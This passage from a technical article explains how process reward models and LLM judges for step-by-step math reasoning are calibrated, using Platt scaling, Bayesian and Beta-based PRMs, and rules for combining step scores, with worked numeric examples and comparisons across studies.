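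That comparison probably understates what quantile regression can do. Ma and colleagues tested a version that trains only a single layer on top of the PRM's stored internal states, while Park and colleagues also adjusted the PRM's inner layers. On AIME, the new method's ECE was between 0.09 and 0.42, mostly well above the figures Park and colleagues report. The two papers also give different errors for the original PRM, so their test conditions must have differed. Ma and colleagues note that their method cannot make up for a PRM that ranks solutions unreliably.

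### A change of solver

A PRM never receives information about which model will continue the solution, so it cannot be calibrated for success with every solver. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, use this to split the error into two parts. Let r be the PRM's score, q₁ the success probability of the solver that produced the training labels, and q₂ that of the solver now in use:

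r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂)

If r = 0.85, q₁ = 0.75 and q₂ = 0.45, the score is 0.40 too high for the second solver. The PRM's error on the first solver accounts for 0.10 of this, and the difference between the solvers accounts for the other 0.30. Better training can reduce the 0.10, but even a perfect PRM for the first solver would give a score 0.30 too high for the second.

Qiao and colleagues call these parts PRM uncertainty and policy uncertainty, where "policy" means the solver. To study the first, they trained a PRM for questions with images and tested it on held-out labels of the same kind. The errors centred on zero for familiar types of problem but were much larger for geometry problems left out of training. When they then measured success with a solver of only 2 billion parameters, the PRM's scores were too high on average, even for familiar types of problem.

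The split assumes that the PRM was trained to predict success. A PRM trained on correctness might give 0.94 to the correct step from which a solver succeeds 30% of the time. The equation counts the difference of 0.64 as PRM uncertainty, although more training on the same labels would not reduce it.

Their remedy, BayesianPRM, has several output heads that each give a score. A small network weights each head by how well it is likely to predict continuation results for steps of this kind. Each weight is then multiplied by exp(−r/β), where r is the head's score, which favours lower scores. If two equally weighted heads give 0.9 and 0.5, their average is 0.70. With β = 0.4, the normalized weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and the combined score falls to 0.61.

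Across four sets of image questions, this reduced the average ECE from 0.257 to 0.186. But the downward correction is the same for every solver, so it should help when the new solver is weaker than the one that produced the labels and could make the scores worse when the new solver is stronger.

A third problem is that the labels themselves are noisy. Three successes in four continuations and 12 in 16 both give 0.75, but the second is much better evidence. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* therefore trains a PRM, called BetaPRM, on the counts instead of the ratio. The model predicts a mean μ for the success probability and a concentration κ, which is high when the model is sure of the mean. The standard deviation is

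σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For μ = 0.8, σ is 0.20 when κ is 3 and 0.10 when κ is 15. A program can stop sampling solutions once the best one's score minus a margin based on σ is higher than every other solution's score plus its own margin. This used up to 34% fewer tokens than always drawing 16 solutions and gave more accurate answers.

A process reward model (PRM) can get better at selecting answers without becoming better calibrated. When Qiao and colleagues tested BetaPRM, it picked right answers from 16 candidates slightly more often than an ordinary PRM (55.7% against 55.0%), but its average expected calibration error was worse (0.286 against 0.257).

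### A judge calibrated with a hundred labelled solutions

In all these studies, the target was eventual success, but Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrate a judge for correctness. Their "decision model" is a language model with 26 billion parameters and an added output layer, which they trained to choose between named options without writing text. It had no training on step labels. To reduce bias towards whichever option comes first, the program runs each question with the options in both orders and averages the probabilities.

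The program then applies Platt scaling, which adjusts a probability p with two fitted numbers, a and b:

r = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns a logit back into a probability. The number a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. As long as a is positive, the scores keep the same order.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tested step scores on ProcessBench, with 16,548 labelled steps. They compared the decision model with the 7-billion-parameter PRM from Zhang and colleagues and with an ordinary prompted judge, built on the same base model as the decision model:

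| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge, original | 0.940 | 0.211 | 0.122 |
| Ordinary judge, recalibrated | 0.940 | 0.015 | 0.058 |
| PRM, recalibrated | 0.954 | 0.012 | 0.051 |
| Decision model, original | 0.972 | 0.073 | 0.051 |
| Decision model, recalibrated | 0.972 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Recalibration nearly removes the differences in ECE. The ordinary judge is badly overconfident or underconfident before recalibration and almost as well calibrated as the decision model afterwards, while its AUROC stays at 0.940. The decision model's remaining advantage is better ranking, which is reflected in the Brier score. The comparison with the PRM also involves models of very different sizes, and Agnihotri and Kapoor expect that a 72-billion-parameter PRM would do better.

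The recalibration used 100 labels, each covering a whole solution. Each solution has about five labelled steps, so the total is nearly 500 steps.

They also used a version of the judge as a training reward. It scored whether the final answer was correct without seeing the correct answer, and it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the correct answers gave 76.9%, and training with random rewards gave 72.8%. The ordinary judge reached 75.5%, which is too close to 76.8% for a single run to show a difference. Calibration may matter little in this kind of training, because the algorithm compares answers to the same question and so depends mostly on their ranking.

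The fitted values of a and b also depend on the mix of problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted them on a set of answers, 36% of which were right. On the full training set, where right answers were more common, the scores were slightly too low. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the average score was 0.28 but only 17% of answers were right. If only the proportion of right answers had changed, Bayes' rule would require lowering b by about 1.0, which would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.27. Refitting a and b on new labels from the harder problems would be safer.

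Recalibration worked less well on programming tasks. The fit from mathematics gave an ECE of 0.142, and recalibrating with 100 programming labels reduced it only to 0.090. Before any recalibration, 74% of the programs that the judge scored above 0.9 were correct. The judge reads a program without running it, so it may be unable to tell which programs fail on an unusual input.

Another experiment connects step correctness with eventual success. For 800 failed solutions, the small model tried again from just before the step the judge had flagged as the first error, and from just after it. It succeeded 13.3% of the time when it restarted before the step and 6.9% when it restarted after. Restarting around randomly chosen steps showed no such difference. The flagged steps were therefore often real mistakes, although the model sometimes recovered from them.

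### From step scores to a score for the solution

Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, a programming tutorial by a research organisation, shows what can go wrong when a program combines step scores. The question is how many cookies each of 16 people gets if Beth bakes "4x 2 dozen batches". A language model gives the probability that each step is correct, assuming that the earlier ones are:

| Step | Probability |
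|---|---|
| 4 · 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
| 12 · 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| The final answer is 6 | 0.83 |

All four steps are right, but the product of their scores is 0.76 · 0.57 · 0.51 · 0.83 = 0.18. The minimum score is 0.51 and the last is 0.83.

Multiplying is valid here in principle, because the probability that all steps are correct is

p(1) · p(2 | 1) · p(3 | 1, 2) · p(4 | 1, 2, 3)

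and Ought's prompt asks for exactly these conditional probabilities. The steps do not have to be independent. They do if a judge scores each step without assuming that the earlier ones are correct. Suppose two steps rely on the same reading of the question, each has a probability of 0.8, and they are always right or wrong together. The chance that both are right is then 0.8, but the product is 0.64.

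If the four cookie scores were separate probabilities of this kind, the chance that all the steps are correct could be anything from 0 to 0.51, the lowest of the four scores. The chance equals the lowest score when every solution that contains an error has an error at its lowest-scoring step.

Even when the step scores are conditional probabilities, multiplying them magnifies calibration errors. Suppose labelled examples showed that this judge's scores were too low and that b should be 1.5, with a = 1. The four scores would rise to 0.93, 0.86, 0.82 and 0.96, and their product would rise from 0.18 to 0.63. Over 20 steps, scores of 0.99 give a product of 0.82, while scores of 0.95 give 0.36. An error of 0.04 in every step score therefore more than halves the solution's score, though it hardly affects the ECE of the step scores.

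Ought asks how anyone could be confident in a long argument if every extra step lowers the product. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge can also avoid multiplying by evaluating the whole solution at once and dividing its probability between "no error" and each possible position of the first error. The probability of "no error" is then a score for the solution. For partial credit, they compute the expected share of steps before the first error. If a four-step solution has a 50% chance of no error and a 50% chance that the first error is at step 3, this share is 0.5 + 0.5 · 2/4 = 0.75.

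*Grounding the Score* (2026) instead uses the geometric mean, which for the cookie problem is 0.18^(1/4) = 0.65. This removes the penalty for length and still reacts to a single very low score. But the result is a typical step score, not the probability that the solution is correct.

For PRMs that predict eventual success, Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score works best, since it covers the whole solution. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model* (2024) reports the same result for a PRM trained on soft continuation labels. Using only the last score ignores the earlier ones, as an outcome reward model would, but the PRM still chose better solutions than an outcome reward model did. The paper suggests that training on steps gave the PRM a better internal representation of the solution.

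For step correctness, the last score is a poor choice because the last step often only repeats an earlier result. In the cookie problem, "the final answer is 6" would follow from the third step even if that step were wrong. Using the last score did poorly in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) when the PRM was trained on human labels.

For four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Taking the minimum for these PRMs therefore often means scoring the final answer, even though the rule appears to look for the weakest step.

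### A few labels for recalibration or for demonstrations

Someone with a few labelled steps can use them to rescale a judge's scores or put them in its prompt as demonstrations. Rescaling needs more labels than a prompt usually holds. If five steps with scores near 0.9 all turn out to be correct, the true share of correct steps at that score could still be 60%. If 90 out of 100 such steps are correct, the estimated share has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

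The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one fitted number. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) measured how many labels different methods need for each type of question. With 10 labels per type, temperature scaling reached an average ECE of 0.089, and 320 labels lowered it only to 0.078. Platt scaling did better with 40 or more labels and reached 0.046 with 320. Methods that fit a more flexible curve needed 40 to 80 labels to improve calibration substantially.

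The extra number in Platt scaling matters because temperature scaling always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it could not correct a judge that gives about 0.5 to steps that are nearly always right. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also recommends Platt scaling when labels are scarce, since more flexible curves tended to overfit the examples.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared two uses of the same human-rated examples, rescaling the judge's scores and adding the examples to its prompt. With fewer than about 40 examples, adding them to the prompt helped, but rescaling gave no reliable improvement. Examples in the prompt can also change how the judge ranks steps, which Platt scaling with a positive *a* cannot do.

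If only a few labels are available, they are therefore better used as demonstrations. Recalibration becomes worthwhile with several dozen more. It should follow the choice of prompt, because new demonstrations change the scores. It also needs labeled examples that are not in the prompt, because the prompt already contains the verdicts on the demonstrations.

The few-shot likelihood reward is the probability of a text, so it would not be the probability that the reasoning is correct even if demonstrations made it rank rationales perfectly. With enough labels, a Platt-style fit could convert log-likelihoods into calibrated probabilities. But likelihood often ranks responses to the same question little better than chance. For such questions, the fitted curve would be almost flat and would give every response a score close to the base rate.
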